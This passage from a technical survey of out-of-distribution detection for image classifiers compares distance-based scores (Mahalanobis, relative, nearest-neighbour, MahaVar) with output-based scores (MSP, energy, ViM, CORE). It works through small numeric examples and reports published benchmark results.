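The length of a feature vector can also carry useful information, which scaling to unit length removes. Janiak and colleagues therefore divide each feature vector z by ‖z‖^β, where β = 0 leaves it unchanged and β = 1 gives it unit length. The best β varied with the model and dataset. They choose β using only measurements of the ID features, which often gave better detection than fixing β at 0 or 1.

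Scaling feature vectors to unit length also affects whether a constant added to the diagonal is small relative to the variances. The variances of unit-length vectors add up to at most 1 over all directions, so with ResNet-50's 2,048 features they average less than 0.0005. Kim and Yoon add 0.001, more than twice that average, which moves their detector well towards ordinary distance. This may partly explain why ordinary distance did nearly as well in their ImageNet tests, with a mean AUROC of 87.39% against 87.75% for their detector. Builders can check whether a constant from published code is suitable by comparing it with the actual variances before using it.

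### Relative Mahalanobis distance

Near-OOD inputs share most of their features with the training data, and the few that give them away can get lost in a distance summed over hundreds of directions. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, address this by subtracting a background distance. They fit one more Gaussian to all the training features together, ignoring the classes, and compute the squared distance d₀(z) from its mean using its own covariance. The relative distance to class c is

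d_c(z) − d₀(z)

and the smallest one, negated, is again the score. Apart from a constant, this compares how probable the features are under one class with how probable they are under the training data as a whole.

In the two-class example with equally large classes, the overall mean is (3, 0). The overall horizontal variance is 13, the sum of 4 within the classes and 9 between their means. The vertical variance is still 0.25.

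| Point | Smallest squared distance | Background distance | Relative distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), the mean of A | 0 | 0.69 | −0.69 |
| (−3, 0) | 2.25 | 2.77 | −0.52 |
| (3, 0) | 2.25 | 0 | 2.25 |
| (0, 1.5) | 9 | 9.69 | −0.69 |

The relative distance ranks (3, 0), halfway between the classes, as the least familiar of the four. It also gives (0, 1.5) the same score as A's mean, because the classes do not differ vertically, so the vertical deviation appears equally in both distances and cancels. For near-OOD inputs, this removes variation that has little to do with the classes, but the score does not detect an input that is unusual only in such directions.

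Janiak and colleagues found that relative distance worked better than plain distance in most of their settings. The gains were largest for networks pretrained on other data and never fine-tuned on ImageNet. The cancellation plausibly explains this, since such networks probably extract many features that don't help distinguish ImageNet's classes.

### Nearest-neighbour distance

All the scores so far summarise a class by its mean and a covariance, which works badly when the class consists of separate groups. If a vehicle class has a cluster of cars at (−2, 0) and a cluster of lorries at (2, 0), its mean lies in the empty space between them, and the Mahalanobis detector scores inputs at that mean as the most typical.

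The *k-nearest-neighbour distance* avoids the problem by comparing the input with individual training examples. Sun and colleagues introduced it for OOD detection in 2022, according to Kim and Yoon. The detector stores the training features, usually scaled to unit length, and finds the k-th closest one to the new input. The score is the negative of that distance. In the vehicle example, a point midway between the clusters has a nearest-neighbour distance of about 2, while a typical car has many close neighbours.

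With k = 1, a single odd or mislabelled training image can make an OOD input look familiar. A large k prevents this but makes rare kinds of ID input look unfamiliar because they have few neighbours. Kim and Yoon tuned k to 3 for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and to 1 for CIFAR-100.

The method also has to store and search the training features. ResNet-50's features for all of ImageNet's training images take up about 10 gigabytes at 32-bit precision. Kim and Yoon kept a random 1% of the training features, so their results may understate what a full index would achieve. The method still had the highest AUROC in their main comparison on CIFAR-10, at 91.81%. They suggest that methods without a Gaussian assumption may suit classifiers with few classes.

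### Many dimensions and many classes

In *Provable Guarantees for Understanding Out-of-distribution Detection*, Morteza and Li (2021) studied how distance-based detection changes with the number of feature dimensions and classes. They simulated in-distribution features as Gaussian clusters and out-of-distribution features as another Gaussian cluster at a fixed distance from every class mean. FPR95 rose as they added dimensions or classes.

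The first effect arises because ID distances vary more as the number of dimensions grows. Each dimension adds about 1 to the squared Mahalanobis distance between an ID input and its class mean, so with d dimensions the squared distance has an average of d and a standard deviation of √(2d). In Morteza and Li's simulation, the centre of the OOD cluster was at a distance of 10 from each class mean, which added 100 to the average squared distance. With 100 dimensions, the standard deviation for ID inputs is 14, so the gap of 100 is about seven standard deviations. With 1,000 dimensions, the standard deviation is 45, so the same gap is only about two standard deviations and is harder to distinguish from ordinary variation.

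Extra classes make OOD inputs harder to detect because the detector keeps only the smallest distance. An OOD input that is equally far from every class on average will be closer to some of them by chance. In this simulation, taking the smallest of ten distances cuts the average gap from 100 to about 69, and taking the smallest of a hundred cuts it to about 50.

The simulation represents an unfavorable case for adding dimensions because it holds the distance between clusters fixed, so each new dimension adds only noise. A real network with more features may also separate its classes further.

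### What the smallest distance hides

In the two-class example, the points (−3, 0) and (3, 0) have the same smallest squared distance, 2.25. Their squared distances to A and B together are very different, at (2.25, 20.25) for (−3, 0) and (2.25, 2.25) for (3, 0). The first point lies on the side of A away from B, so it clearly belongs to A or to neither class, while the second is exactly halfway between the classes.

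Whether that difference should count, and in which direction, is open to dispute. Morteza and Li argue that a detector should rank inputs by how probable their features are under the training distribution. For Gaussian classes of equal size, this leads to their *GEM* score, which uses all the distances:

GEM(x) = ln(exp(−d₁/2) + … + exp(−d_C/2))

C is the number of classes. GEM gives −1.12 for (−3, 0) and −0.43 for the halfway point, (3, 0), so the halfway point is more familiar because both classes contribute to the density there.

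GEM performed almost the same as the smallest distance alone. On CIFAR-100, its average AUROC was 82.67%, compared with 82.70% for the Mahalanobis detector. The largest term dominates GEM's sum, and the other terms together can add at most ln C to the score, or 4.6 for 100 classes. That is small compared with how much distances normally vary in hundreds of dimensions.

*MahaVar* makes the opposite judgement. Kim and Yoon take the *Mahalanobis++* score and add the variance of the class distances:

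S(x) = −min d_c(z) + α × Var(d₁(z), …, d_C(z))

The weight α controls how much the variance affects the score. The variance is 81 for (−3, 0) and 0 for (3, 0). With α = 0.05 and no scaling to unit length, (−3, 0) scores 1.80 and (3, 0) scores −2.25, so the halfway point is now less familiar.

Both positions can be right, because the best ranking depends on where ID and OOD features fall, and the density of the training data reflects only the ID features. If OOD inputs often land between classes, a detector should treat inputs in that region as more likely to be OOD, even though some ID inputs also land there.

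Kim and Yoon based their choice on the class distances they observed in ResNet-18 classifiers already trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. When they sorted each input's distances from smallest to largest, ID inputs had one small distance, followed by a sharp jump to a plateau of large, similar ones. OOD inputs had a larger first distance and a weaker jump. On both datasets, the average variance for ID inputs was well above the median variance for every OOD set.

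### Neural collapse

Kim and Yoon attribute this pattern to *neural collapse*, which Papyan and colleagues described in 2020. It happens when a network continues to train after it already classifies its training data without error. The features of each class gather more tightly around the class mean, and the means move towards an evenly spaced arrangement. In that arrangement, all the means have the same length when measured from their common centre, and every pair has a cosine of −1/(C − 1). With three classes they point 120 degrees apart in a plane, and with 1,000 classes each pair is almost at a right angle.

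The output layer's weight vectors also line up with the class means, and the network comes to predict the class with the nearest mean. This arrangement resembles the even spread of weight vectors that Pearce and colleagues linked to MSP's success. Complete collapse is rare, but many networks show the same tendencies well before the end of training.

Under complete collapse, an ID input lies exactly on its own class mean and at the same distance K from all the others. One of its squared distances is 0 and the other C − 1 are K², so their variance is

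(C − 1)K⁴ / C²

Kim and Yoon prove a version that allows some spread. They assume that every ID feature vector lies within distance ε of its class mean, that the means are evenly spaced, and that ε is less than half K. The variance for any ID input then lies between two bounds, both of which approach the formula above as ε shrinks. The proof uses ordinary distance, and they state that a similar bound holds for the Mahalanobis distance.

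### What the theorem covers

A second theorem applies to features measured from the overall mean and scaled to unit length. It guarantees that ID inputs have the higher variance if the OOD feature vector is close enough to perpendicular to every class mean. Even in the best case, the cosines must be below about 1/√(C − 1), where C is the number of classes. This limit is 0.33 for ten classes and 0.03 for 1,000.

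Real OOD inputs can be far outside this range. *GEODE* (Abrahao, 2026) reports that in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the cosine between OOD features and the nearest class mean averaged 0.72 for near-OOD inputs and 0.70 for far-OOD inputs. Kim and Yoon also show that wherever the theorem's condition holds, the smallest distance already ranks the two inputs correctly, so the theorem doesn't cover the cases where the extra term is needed.

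A corollary covers those cases. With evenly spaced means, the variance depends only on the share of the feature vector's squared length that lies in the subspace spanned by the class means. We can illustrate this by comparing three unit-length vectors when there are three classes, with means 120 degrees apart on a circle of radius 1.

| Feature vector | Squared distances to the three means | Variance |
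|---|---|---|
| On a class mean | 0, 3, 3 | 2 |
| In the same plane, midway between two classes | 1, 1, 4 | 2 |
| At a right angle to the plane | 2, 2, 2 | 0 |

The variance is the same on a class mean and midway between two classes, and it drops only when the vector leaves the plane. So under ideal collapse, the term measures departure from the subspace of the class means rather than the sharp minimum that inspired it. Detectors such as ViM also use this departure as a signal. An OOD input inside the subspace gets no lower variance than an ID input.

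Real networks only approximate this. Kim and Yoon checked 22 combinations of network and dataset, all with at least as many feature dimensions as classes. In every one, the average share of squared length inside the subspace was higher for ID inputs than for OOD inputs. The theory also requires subtracting the overall mean, but they skip this step because it lowered MahaVar's mean AUROC on ResNet-50 from 88.24% to 85.31%.

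### MahaVar's results

The figures below are Kim and Yoon's averages over all OOD sets. For ImageNet, they are also averaged over ResNet-50 and two transformers, Swin-B and ViT-B.

| Detector | ImageNet AUROC / FPR95 | CIFAR-10 AUROC / FPR95 | CIFAR-100 AUROC / FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-nearest neighbours | 83.36% / 63.07% | 91.81% / 45.73% | 78.35% / 78.69% |
| Mahalanobis | 80.24% / 62.86% | 88.12% / 66.50% | 66.85% / 90.68% |
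| Mahalanobis++ | 87.75% / 47.42% | 90.80% / 49.64% | 82.75% / 70.33% |
| MahaVar | 88.64% / 44.74% | 91.12% / 45.56% | 83.80% / 68.03% |

Scaling to unit length accounts for most of the improvement over the plain Mahalanobis detector, and the variance term adds about a point of AUROC or less. Kim and Yoon don't report how much their results vary between training runs. In Zhan and colleagues' experiment, MSP's results varied between runs by more than the variance term adds here. The plain detector's AUROC of 66.85% on CIFAR-100 is also far below the 82.70% that Morteza and Li list, though they used a different network and different OOD sets.

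With CIFAR-10 as the training data and house numbers as the OOD inputs, adding the variance term raised FPR95 from 60.15% to 83.94%, a serious failure that is not visible in the averages. With photographs of scenes as the OOD inputs, it lowered FPR95 from 49.18% to 35.61%.

Variance is useful only as an addition to the distance score. On its own it reached a mean AUROC of 59.91% on ImageNet, because an input can be far from every class and still have very unequal distances to them. In the two-class example without unit-length scaling, the point (−30, 0) has squared distances of 225 and 324, with a variance of about 2,450. At α = 0.2 it scores 265, while A's own mean scores 4. Scaling features to unit length limits the distances, but too large an α still makes detection worse. For ResNet-50, AUROC on the validation data rose from 92.25% without the variance term to 92.75% at α = 0.05, then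 fell to 89.30% at α = 0.2.

Kim and Yoon chose α using a validation set of OOD images, and they acknowledge that builders rarely have such a set that matches future inputs. They also tried dividing the variance by the smallest distance, which needs no α. On ResNet-50, this gave an FPR95 of 39.96%, slightly better than the tuned version's 41.27%, but the ratio could become unstable when the smallest distance is close to zero.

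The variance has to be computed over most of the classes. On ResNet-50, tuning gave no weight to a variance computed over only the nearest 100 classes or fewer, or to the gap between the two nearest classes.

### More classes than feature dimensions

Kim and Yoon expect a weaker effect when a network has fewer feature dimensions than classes. Evenly spaced means for C classes need at least C − 1 dimensions, so ViT-B, with 768, can't evenly space the means of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The class means can also span all 768 dimensions, in which case no part of an OOD input's feature vector can lie outside their subspace.

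| Network | Feature dimensions | Dimensions per class | AUROC gain over Mahalanobis++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 2,048 | 2.05 | 1.19 points |
| Swin-B | 1,024 | 1.02 | 1.20 points |
| ViT-B | 768 | 0.77 | 0.30 points |

ViT-B fits the explanation, but Swin-B fits it less well. Evenly spaced class means would take up 999 of Swin-B's 1,024 feature dimensions and leave only 25, yet Swin-B gained as much as ResNet-50, which would have over a thousand left. The rule that the feature dimension should at least match the number of classes is a reasonable first check, but three networks that also differ in design and training are not enough to establish it.

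### When tighter clusters make detection worse

Forcing features to cluster more tightly can worsen OOD detection, even if distance-based detectors rely on the pattern that neural collapse produces. Ray (2026), in *Don't Collapse Your Features*, tested this on CIFAR-10 with CenterLoss, an extra training term that pulls each feature vector towards its class mean. Classification accuracy improved, but the mean AUROC for OOD detection fell from 94.83% to 93.66%. Ray's explanation is that overly tight clusters reduce the margins between classes and distort the covariance.

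The drop is small, and the detector combined the Mahalanobis distance with two other signals in a small network. That network was trained partly on images of house numbers, and one of the three OOD test sets consisted of other images from the same collection. The experiment shows that better accuracy and tighter classes don't guarantee better detection, but it is weak evidence about how much tight clusters harm a detector that uses only the Mahalanobis distance.

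Other researchers disagree about the effects of collapse in general. *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (2025) argues that collapse helps detection by separating the classes, but that the same compression may remove the variety of features a network needs to handle new data. *Breaking Semantic Hegemony* (2026) argues that the compression makes networks fail to detect simple geometric patterns. In *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization*, Ding, Liu and colleagues (2026) found feature collapse in networks trained with LogitNorm, a method meant to reduce overconfidence, and designed a replacement.

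Janiak and colleagues' measurements suggest that how well Mahalanobis detection works depends on both how tightly each class is concentrated and how many directions the features vary in locally. Across their networks, neither property alone was enough to explain the results.

Training can also improve one kind of score while ruining another. Abrahao re-created PFS, a training method that pushes OOD features into directions the output layer ignores. The logits then carry almost no signal for such inputs, so MSP detects them well, with an AUROC of 93.75% on near-OOD inputs for CIFAR-10. Nearest-neighbour distance on the same network reached only 14.38%, far below chance. Abrahao attributes this to the loss of differences in distance between classes. That can't be the whole explanation, because features at a right angle to tight ID clusters should be far from all of them and so easy to detect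 by distance. A distance-based detector therefore needs to be tested again after any change to how the classifier is trained, even if MSP has improved.

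## What each reduction to fewer numbers discards

A classifier turns an input into features, the features into logits, and the logits into a softmax vector. Maximum softmax probability (MSP) then keeps only the largest entry. Each step can give two different inputs the same output, and any score computed from that output will be the same for both.

For example, suppose a classifier uses four features to distinguish cats, dogs and trucks. Its output layer copies the first three features into the three logits and gives the fourth a weight of zero. The table splits the reduction from the softmax vector to its maximum into two steps, sorting the entries and then keeping only the largest, because entropy and other scores that measure the distribution's shape need only the sorted entries.

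| Step | Two inputs that become the same | What disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Features to logits | (4, 2, 0, 0.5) and (4, 2, 0, 1) | directions that the output layer ignores |
| Logits to softmax vector | (4, 2, 0) and (−6, −8, −10) | an offset common to all logits |
| Softmax vector to sorted entries | (0.70, 0.29, 0.01) and (0.70, 0.01, 0.29) | which class has which probability |
| Sorted entries to maximum | (0.70, 0.29, 0.01) and (0.70, 0.15, 0.15) | how the other classes share the rest |

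A step harms detection only if ID and OOD inputs differ in the part that disappears.

### What the features already lack

Some useful information never reaches the features. In *Domain Feature Collapse*, Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025) studied classifiers whose training images all come from one domain, such as X-rays. Knowing that an image is an X-ray would help a detector reject a photograph of a handwritten digit, but it does not help the classifier tell diseases apart, because every training image is an X-ray. They prove that a network that keeps only what it needs to predict the class loses all information about the domain. Classifiers trained on medical images had an FPR95 of 53% on handwritten digits.

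The theorem describes ideal compression, which real networks only approach, and it assumes that domain features are independent of class features. A ResNet-50 fine-tuned on single-domain data had an FPR95 of 38.9% on images from other domains. Random scores would give 95%, so the network had kept some domain information. Nearest-neighbour distance in a pretrained network without fine-tuning lowered the FPR95 to 0.9%. But the pretrained network did worse than the fine-tuned one on new classes from the same domain, with 79.7% against 61.8%. Yang, Kar and colleagues therefore use the pretrained features to reject images from other domains, then check the rest with a detector on the classifier's own features.

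### Directions that the output layer ignores

When a network has more features than classes, its feature vector can change in some directions without changing any logit. These directions form the *null space* of the output layer. A ResNet-50 on ImageNet has 2,048 features and 1,000 classes, so at least 1,048 independent directions have no effect on the logits. ViT-B has fewer features than ImageNet has classes, so it is possible for every direction to affect the logits. If every direction does, the logits determine the features exactly and this step loses no information.

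*ViM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes earlier work that changed images until they looked nothing like the training images, while moving their features only within the null space. The classifier remained confident. That work also scored inputs by the angle between the feature vector and the directions that the output layer uses. Wang and colleagues tested this score on an ImageNet classifier with textures as the OOD inputs. It reached an AUROC of 95.50%, compared with 81.09% for the energy score and 86.92% for the best score based on the softmax vector.

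Their own detector, also called ViM, adds a measure of unusual features to the logits:

1. Shift the origin of the feature space so that the output layer's added constants disappear.
2. Find the D directions along which the training features extend furthest from this origin. These span the *principal space*.
3. For a new input, compute the *residual* r(x), the length of the part of its feature vector outside the principal space.
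4. Multiply r(x) by a constant α, which is the average largest logit of the training images divided by their average residual. The result serves as the logit of an extra "none of these" class.
5. Apply the softmax to all C + 1 logits and take the probability of the extra class:

ViM(x) = exp(α r(x)) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_C) + exp(α r(x)))

A higher value means a less familiar input. With the sign flipped to the usual direction, ViM ranks inputs exactly as this expression does:

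energy score(x) − α r(x)

In the four-feature example, suppose the principal space covers the first three features. If the training images have an average largest logit of 4 and an average residual of 0.5, then α is 8. The input (4, 2, 0, 0.5) gets an extra logit of 4 and a ViM score of 0.46. The input (4, 2, 0, 1) gets an extra logit of 8 and a ViM score of 0.98. Both inputs have an MSP of 0.87 and an energy score of 4.14.

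Wang and colleagues tested BiT, a ResNet variant trained on ImageNet, on four OOD sets: textures, plant and animal species from iNaturalist, images chosen to fool detectors (ImageNet-O), and varied photographs (OpenImage-O). The figures are AUROCs.

| Score | Textures | iNaturalist | ImageNet-O | OpenImage-O | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 79.80% | 87.92% | 57.12% | 84.16% | 77.25% |
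| Energy score | 81.09% | 84.47% | 63.59% | 84.77% | 78.48% |
| KL-Matching | 86.92% | 92.95% | 65.68% | 88.96% | 83.63% |
| Residual alone | 97.66% | 76.76% | 81.57% | 80.58% | 84.14% |
| Mahalanobis | 97.33% | 85.70% | 80.37% | 83.10% | 86.62% |
| ViM | 98.92% | 89.30% | 83.87% | 91.54% | 90.91% |

The residual alone detects textures far better than any score based on the logits, but it does worse than MSP on iNaturalist. ViM combines the residual with the energy score and does better than either one on every set. It gains least where residuals are small. The only set in the table where another method does better than ViM is iNaturalist, which had the smallest average residual of the four. KL-Matching did better there using only the softmax vector.

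These results measure the null-space loss only approximately, because the principal space comes from the training features rather than the output weights, so some of the residual may still affect the logits. The angle score isolates the loss better.

On a ViT-B, ViM improved on the energy score by only 1.3 points, from 94.90% to 96.23%, compared with 12.4 points on BiT. A small gain would be expected if ViT-B's output layer discards no direction. But this ViT-B had also been trained on the much larger ImageNet-21K collection, and its already high scores left less room to improve.

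### The direction of the residual

ViM uses only the length of the residual. Yang, Kim and Bahk (2026), in *CORE*, use a direction instead. They split the feature vector z at the weight vector w of the predicted class:

z∥ = ((z · w) / ‖w‖²) w  and  z⊥ = z − z∥

The predicted class's logit depends only on z∥, apart from any added constant. For each class, CORE averages z⊥ over some training inputs to get a typical direction. A new input's *membership score* is the cosine between its z⊥ and the typical direction of its predicted class. CORE then standardises the membership score and the energy score, using each score's mean and standard deviation on ID data, and adds them.

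Yang, Kim and Bahk describe z⊥ as the part the classifier discards, but this is true only of the predicted class's logit. Other classes' weight vectors still respond to some of it. In the four-feature example, the cat weights point along the first feature. The input (4, 2, 0, 0.5) therefore has z⊥ = (0, 2, 0, 0.5), and the 2 is the dog logit. If this is the typical direction for cats, the two methods react to quite different changes:

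| Features | Logits | Energy score | ViM (higher is less familiar) | CORE's cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 2, 0, 0.5) | (4, 2, 0) | 4.14 | 0.46 | 1.00 |
| (4, 2, 0, 1) | (4, 2, 0) | 4.14 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| (4, 0, 2, 0.5) | (4, 0, 2) | 4.14 | 0.46 | 0.06 |

ViM detects the larger fourth feature, which CORE barely registers. ViM's score does not change when truck replaces dog as the runner-up, but CORE detects that change.

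The next table gives mean AUROCs over eight OOD sets for each classifier.

| Classifier | Energy score | Cosine alone | CORE | ViM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 80.3% | 75.3% | 82.1% | 80.3% |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 77.2% | 76.3% | 80.8% | 78.5% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 82.0% | 84.3% | 86.7% | 82.4% |
| ViT-B, ImageNet | 79.3% | 82.3% | 84.3% | 77.4% |
| Swin-B, ImageNet | 84.0% | 88.2% | 90.7% | 89.6% |

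The network in the ViT-B row has fewer features than classes. If its output layer ignores no direction in feature space, the logits contain all the information used to compute the cosine. In that case, no information was lost before the energy score combined the logits, so it did worse because of how it combined them.

The combined score beat both of its parts on all five classifiers. Yang, Kim and Bahk credit the right angle between z∥ and z⊥, which they say makes the failures of the two scores roughly independent, but scores computed from perpendicular vectors can still be statistically dependent, and the energy score also depends on z⊥ through the other logits. They measured correlations of 0.30 and 0.40, which are low enough for the scores to complement each other. In NNGuide, a detector that combines the energy score with nearest-neighbour similarity, the two parts had a correlation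 of 0.75 on one of the same tests.

CORE did not help with near-OOD inputs on the CIFAR-100 ResNet-18, where its AUROC with CIFAR-10 as the OOD set was 77.4%, compared with 79.2% for the energy score alone. Closely related classes can share the same residual direction, so the cosine adds little there except noise. COMBOOD, which combines Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour distance, also beat CORE on this network, with an average of 87.7%. On ViT-B it scored only 71.2%, but most of the gap to CORE arose because the experiment used 1% of the ImageNet training images. With all of them, COMBOOD scored 83.7% and CORE 85.1%.

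### What the softmax removes

The softmax keeps every difference between logits, because

ln pᵢ − ln pⱼ = zᵢ − zⱼ

It loses only an offset common to all of them, and the energy score is enough to restore it:

zᵢ = ln pᵢ + energy score

Converting logits to softmax probabilities discards only the offset shared by all the logits, though descriptions of this step often make the loss sound larger. Liang, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, argue that different logit patterns can collapse into similar probabilities, and *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers* makes a similar point in favour of MaxLogit. Tiny probabilities can look alike, but their logarithms still show the differences. Comparing MaxLogit with MSP also mixes the loss of the offset with the loss of all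 the other entries. LogitGap, the score Liang and colleagues propose, uses only differences between logits, so one can compute it from the softmax vector.

Rounding is an exception in practice, because in 32-bit arithmetic a probability becomes zero once its logit is more than about 100 below the largest. Computing log-probabilities directly from the logits avoids this loss.

Whether the lost offset is useful depends on the network, and an example from Morteza and Li shows why. Two equally common classes follow normal distributions on a line, with means of 2 and −2 and a variance of 1. x = 2 is at the centre of one class, and x = 6 is four standard deviations from that centre, where the density is about 3,000 times lower. A perfect classifier gives the nearer class a probability of 0.9997 at x = 2 and practically 1 at x = 6, because x = 6 is even less likely to belong to the other class.

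At least two sets of logits produce exactly these probabilities. One set is minus half the squared distance from x to each mean, and the other is linear in x. Every logit differs by x²/2 between the two sets.

| Logits | Energy score at x = 2 | Energy score at x = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| −(x − 2)²/2 and −(x + 2)²/2 | 0.00 | −8.00 |
| 2x − 2 and −2x − 2 | 2.00 | 10.00 |

The squared-distance logits make the outlying point look unfamiliar, while the linear ones make it look more familiar than the centre of a class, even though the standard training loss is the same for both. Liang and colleagues also found that in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs often have similar average logits. Where that holds, the average logit does little to distinguish them.

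### Two vectors with the same maximum

The two remaining steps, sorting and keeping the maximum, can remove all the evidence. Suppose a classifier gives every input one of two softmax vectors:

- pattern A: (0.70, 0.29, 0.01)
- pattern B: (0.70, 0.01, 0.29)

Patterns A and B both have an MSP of 0.70 and an entropy of 0.65. Suppose also that 90% of ID inputs give pattern A and 90% of OOD inputs give pattern B. If the predicted class is cat, for example, real cats would usually have dog as the runner-up, and unfamiliar inputs would usually have truck.

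Every input has the same MSP and the same entropy, so each score has an AUROC of 0.50. A detector that uses the full vector can compute a *likelihood ratio* for each pattern, which is the fraction of ID inputs that give the pattern divided by the fraction of OOD inputs that do. The ratio is 0.9/0.1 = 9 for pattern A and 0.1/0.9 = 0.11 for pattern B.

In 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of random pairs of one ID and one OOD input, the ID input has pattern A and the OOD input has pattern B, and the likelihood ratio ranks these pairs correctly. In another 18%, both inputs have the same pattern, so they tie and the pair counts as half. The AUROC is therefore 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90.

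A threshold between the two patterns accepts 90% of ID inputs and 10% of OOD inputs. To accept 95% of ID inputs, a fixed threshold must also accept pattern B, which means accepting every input. The FPR95 is 100% despite the good AUROC, so a builder who can't reject more than 5% of ID inputs gains nothing here from the full vector.

### When one number is enough

The *Neyman–Pearson lemma*, from 1933, identifies the best possible detector when both distributions are known. For any share of ID inputs that the builder is willing to reject, no rule catches more OOD inputs than rejecting those with the lowest likelihood ratio:

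p_ID(x) / p_OOD(x)

Zhang and Wischik (2022) point out in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* that the ratio also has the highest possible AUROC, because it is best at every such share.

By the *data-processing inequality*, no computation on a vector can add information about where the input came from. A detection rule with access to the full vector can always use just the maximum, so the best rule for the full vector is at least as good as the best rule for the maximum alone. However, a particular score that uses the full vector, such as entropy, may not beat MSP.

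Reducing a vector to one number need not lose anything, because the likelihood ratio is also a single number. A score is as good as the full vector if it orders inputs as the likelihood ratio does. For MSP, this requires that all inputs with the same maximum have the same ratio, and that the ratio rises with the maximum.

The two patterns break the first condition. If OOD inputs also gave pattern A 90% of the time, both patterns would have a ratio of 1, and MSP would lose nothing by ignoring the difference between them. The surgical-instrument classifier in OpenMIBOOD broke the second condition because its output-based scores contained evidence but ranked inputs in the wrong order.

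Any score can therefore be read as an assumption about OOD inputs. Zhang and Wischik work this out for entropy H. Ranking by entropy is optimal if

p_OOD(x) is proportional to exp(H(x)) × p_ID(x)

An input with three equal probabilities has an entropy of ln 3, so the assumption implies that its ratio of OOD to ID frequency is three times that of an input with an entropy of 0. Patterns A and B have the same entropy, so the assumption also implies that OOD inputs produce them in the same 9 to 1 proportion as ID inputs.

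According to *FLatS* (2023), most feature distances also make an assumption. They estimate only how common an input is among ID data and treat OOD inputs as spread evenly over the whole space. This fails when OOD inputs cluster in the middle of the ID data. Suppose ID and OOD values both follow normal distributions with mean 0, but the standard deviation is 1 for ID values and 0.1 for OOD values. Then 0 is the most typical ID value, even though OOD values are ten times as dense there as ID values. A value of 1 is less typical but almost certainly ID.

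This also happens with images. Zhang and Wischik describe an experiment in which a density model trained on CIFAR-10 gave photographs of house numbers higher densities than CIFAR-10's own test images. Ranking inputs by their density in the training data, as Morteza and Li recommend, is therefore optimal only if OOD inputs are spread evenly or the ranking happens to match the likelihood ratio's.

The best score also depends on the task. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, note that the likelihood ratio, the best score for detecting out-of-distribution inputs, doesn't involve the classifier's errors. The best score for deciding which predictions to withhold because they may be wrong is the expected loss on each input. A single number can therefore keep all the information needed for one task and discard much of what is needed for the other.

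### The missing OOD distribution

The Neyman-Pearson lemma's guarantee requires the OOD distribution to be known, and builders rarely know it. *Neyman-Pearson lemma for Bayes factors* (2021) explains that the guarantee does not extend to alternatives with unknown parameters, because the best score then generally depends on the values of those parameters.

In the two-pattern example, suppose the builder sets up the likelihood ratio as before, but the OOD inputs met in use always give pattern A. Then 90% of ID inputs get the same score as the OOD inputs, and the other 10% score lower. The AUROC is 0.45, slightly worse than MSP's 0.50. A detector that uses the full vector can do worse than chance if it is built on a wrong assumption about OOD inputs.

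One response is to train on substitute OOD data. *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) estimates the likelihood ratio for each pixel by training on a collected set of outliers, because real OOD pixels could belong to any class outside the training data. Zhang and Wischik suspect that large collections of real images work well as substitutes because they resemble or overlap the OOD test sets. If so, published results may overstate how well such detectors handle unexpected inputs.

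The best feature for detecting OOD inputs also depends on the assumed OOD distribution, according to *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), which defines a good feature as one that keeps all the relevant information and nothing else. Without assuming a distribution, a developer cannot tell whether a reduction discards useful information or noise.

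### When fewer numbers work better

When the ID and OOD distributions are known, extra entries never make detection worse, because irrelevant ones don't affect the likelihood ratio. Irrelevant entries can make detection worse if the detector has to estimate its weights or weights all entries equally. Suppose one entry separates ID and OOD inputs by two standard deviations, with normally distributed noise. That entry alone gives an AUROC of 0.92. With equal weights, adding nine irrelevant entries with equal, independent noise lowers the AUROC to 0.67, and adding 99 lowers it to 0.56. Liang and colleagues report this kind of noise in the logits of the least likely classes and leave those logits out of their score.

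Learning what is typical also takes data. A detector that tracks how often each class is runner-up to each other class must estimate frequencies for 90 ordered pairs on CIFAR-10, which is feasible with more than 500 training images per pair. ImageNet has 999,000 pairs and about 1.2 million training images, little more than one per pair, so most of the estimates would be guesswork. Comparing inputs with an average profile for each class needs less data, but each ImageNet profile still has 999 independent numbers to estimate.

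With two classes, the softmax vector is (p, 1 − p), so one number determines it. MSP discards only which class has the higher probability, so no shape score can add information to it.

Differences among the small entries are also hard to detect when the softmax vector is nearly one-hot. Patterns A and B are 0.40 apart in Euclidean distance, but (0.999, 0.001, 0) and (0.999, 0, 0.001) are only 0.0014 apart, so the difference between them will barely affect a detector that compares probabilities directly. Taking logarithms would magnify the difference, but also any noise in the tiny entries. For each training image, the standard loss depends only on the probability of the correct class, so it does not directly reward any particular division of the remaining probability among the other classes.

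### No detector for every kind of OOD input

Learning theory confirms that some assumption about the ID and OOD distributions is unavoidable. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) examines when an algorithm trained only on ID data can approach the best achievable detector, as its data grow, for every pair of ID and OOD distributions in a permitted set. The paper proves that this is impossible if the set includes all pairs, since the two distributions may overlap.

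Fang and colleagues show that, for detectors built from fully connected networks, OOD detection is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite, even when the in-distribution and OOD data do not overlap. They also have a positive result for far-OOD detection, where images differ clearly from the training data in both class and style. They conclude that builders should not expect one algorithm to work in every setting.

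Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, relax the requirement by letting the number of training examples depend on the ID distribution. Detection is still not always possible if the only assumption is that ID and OOD inputs don't overlap. It becomes possible if they are more than a known distance τ apart. Their algorithm accepts an input only if it could not be OOD in any permitted case. With a known gap, it accepts the inputs within τ of a training example, which makes it a nearest-neighbour detector with k = 1.

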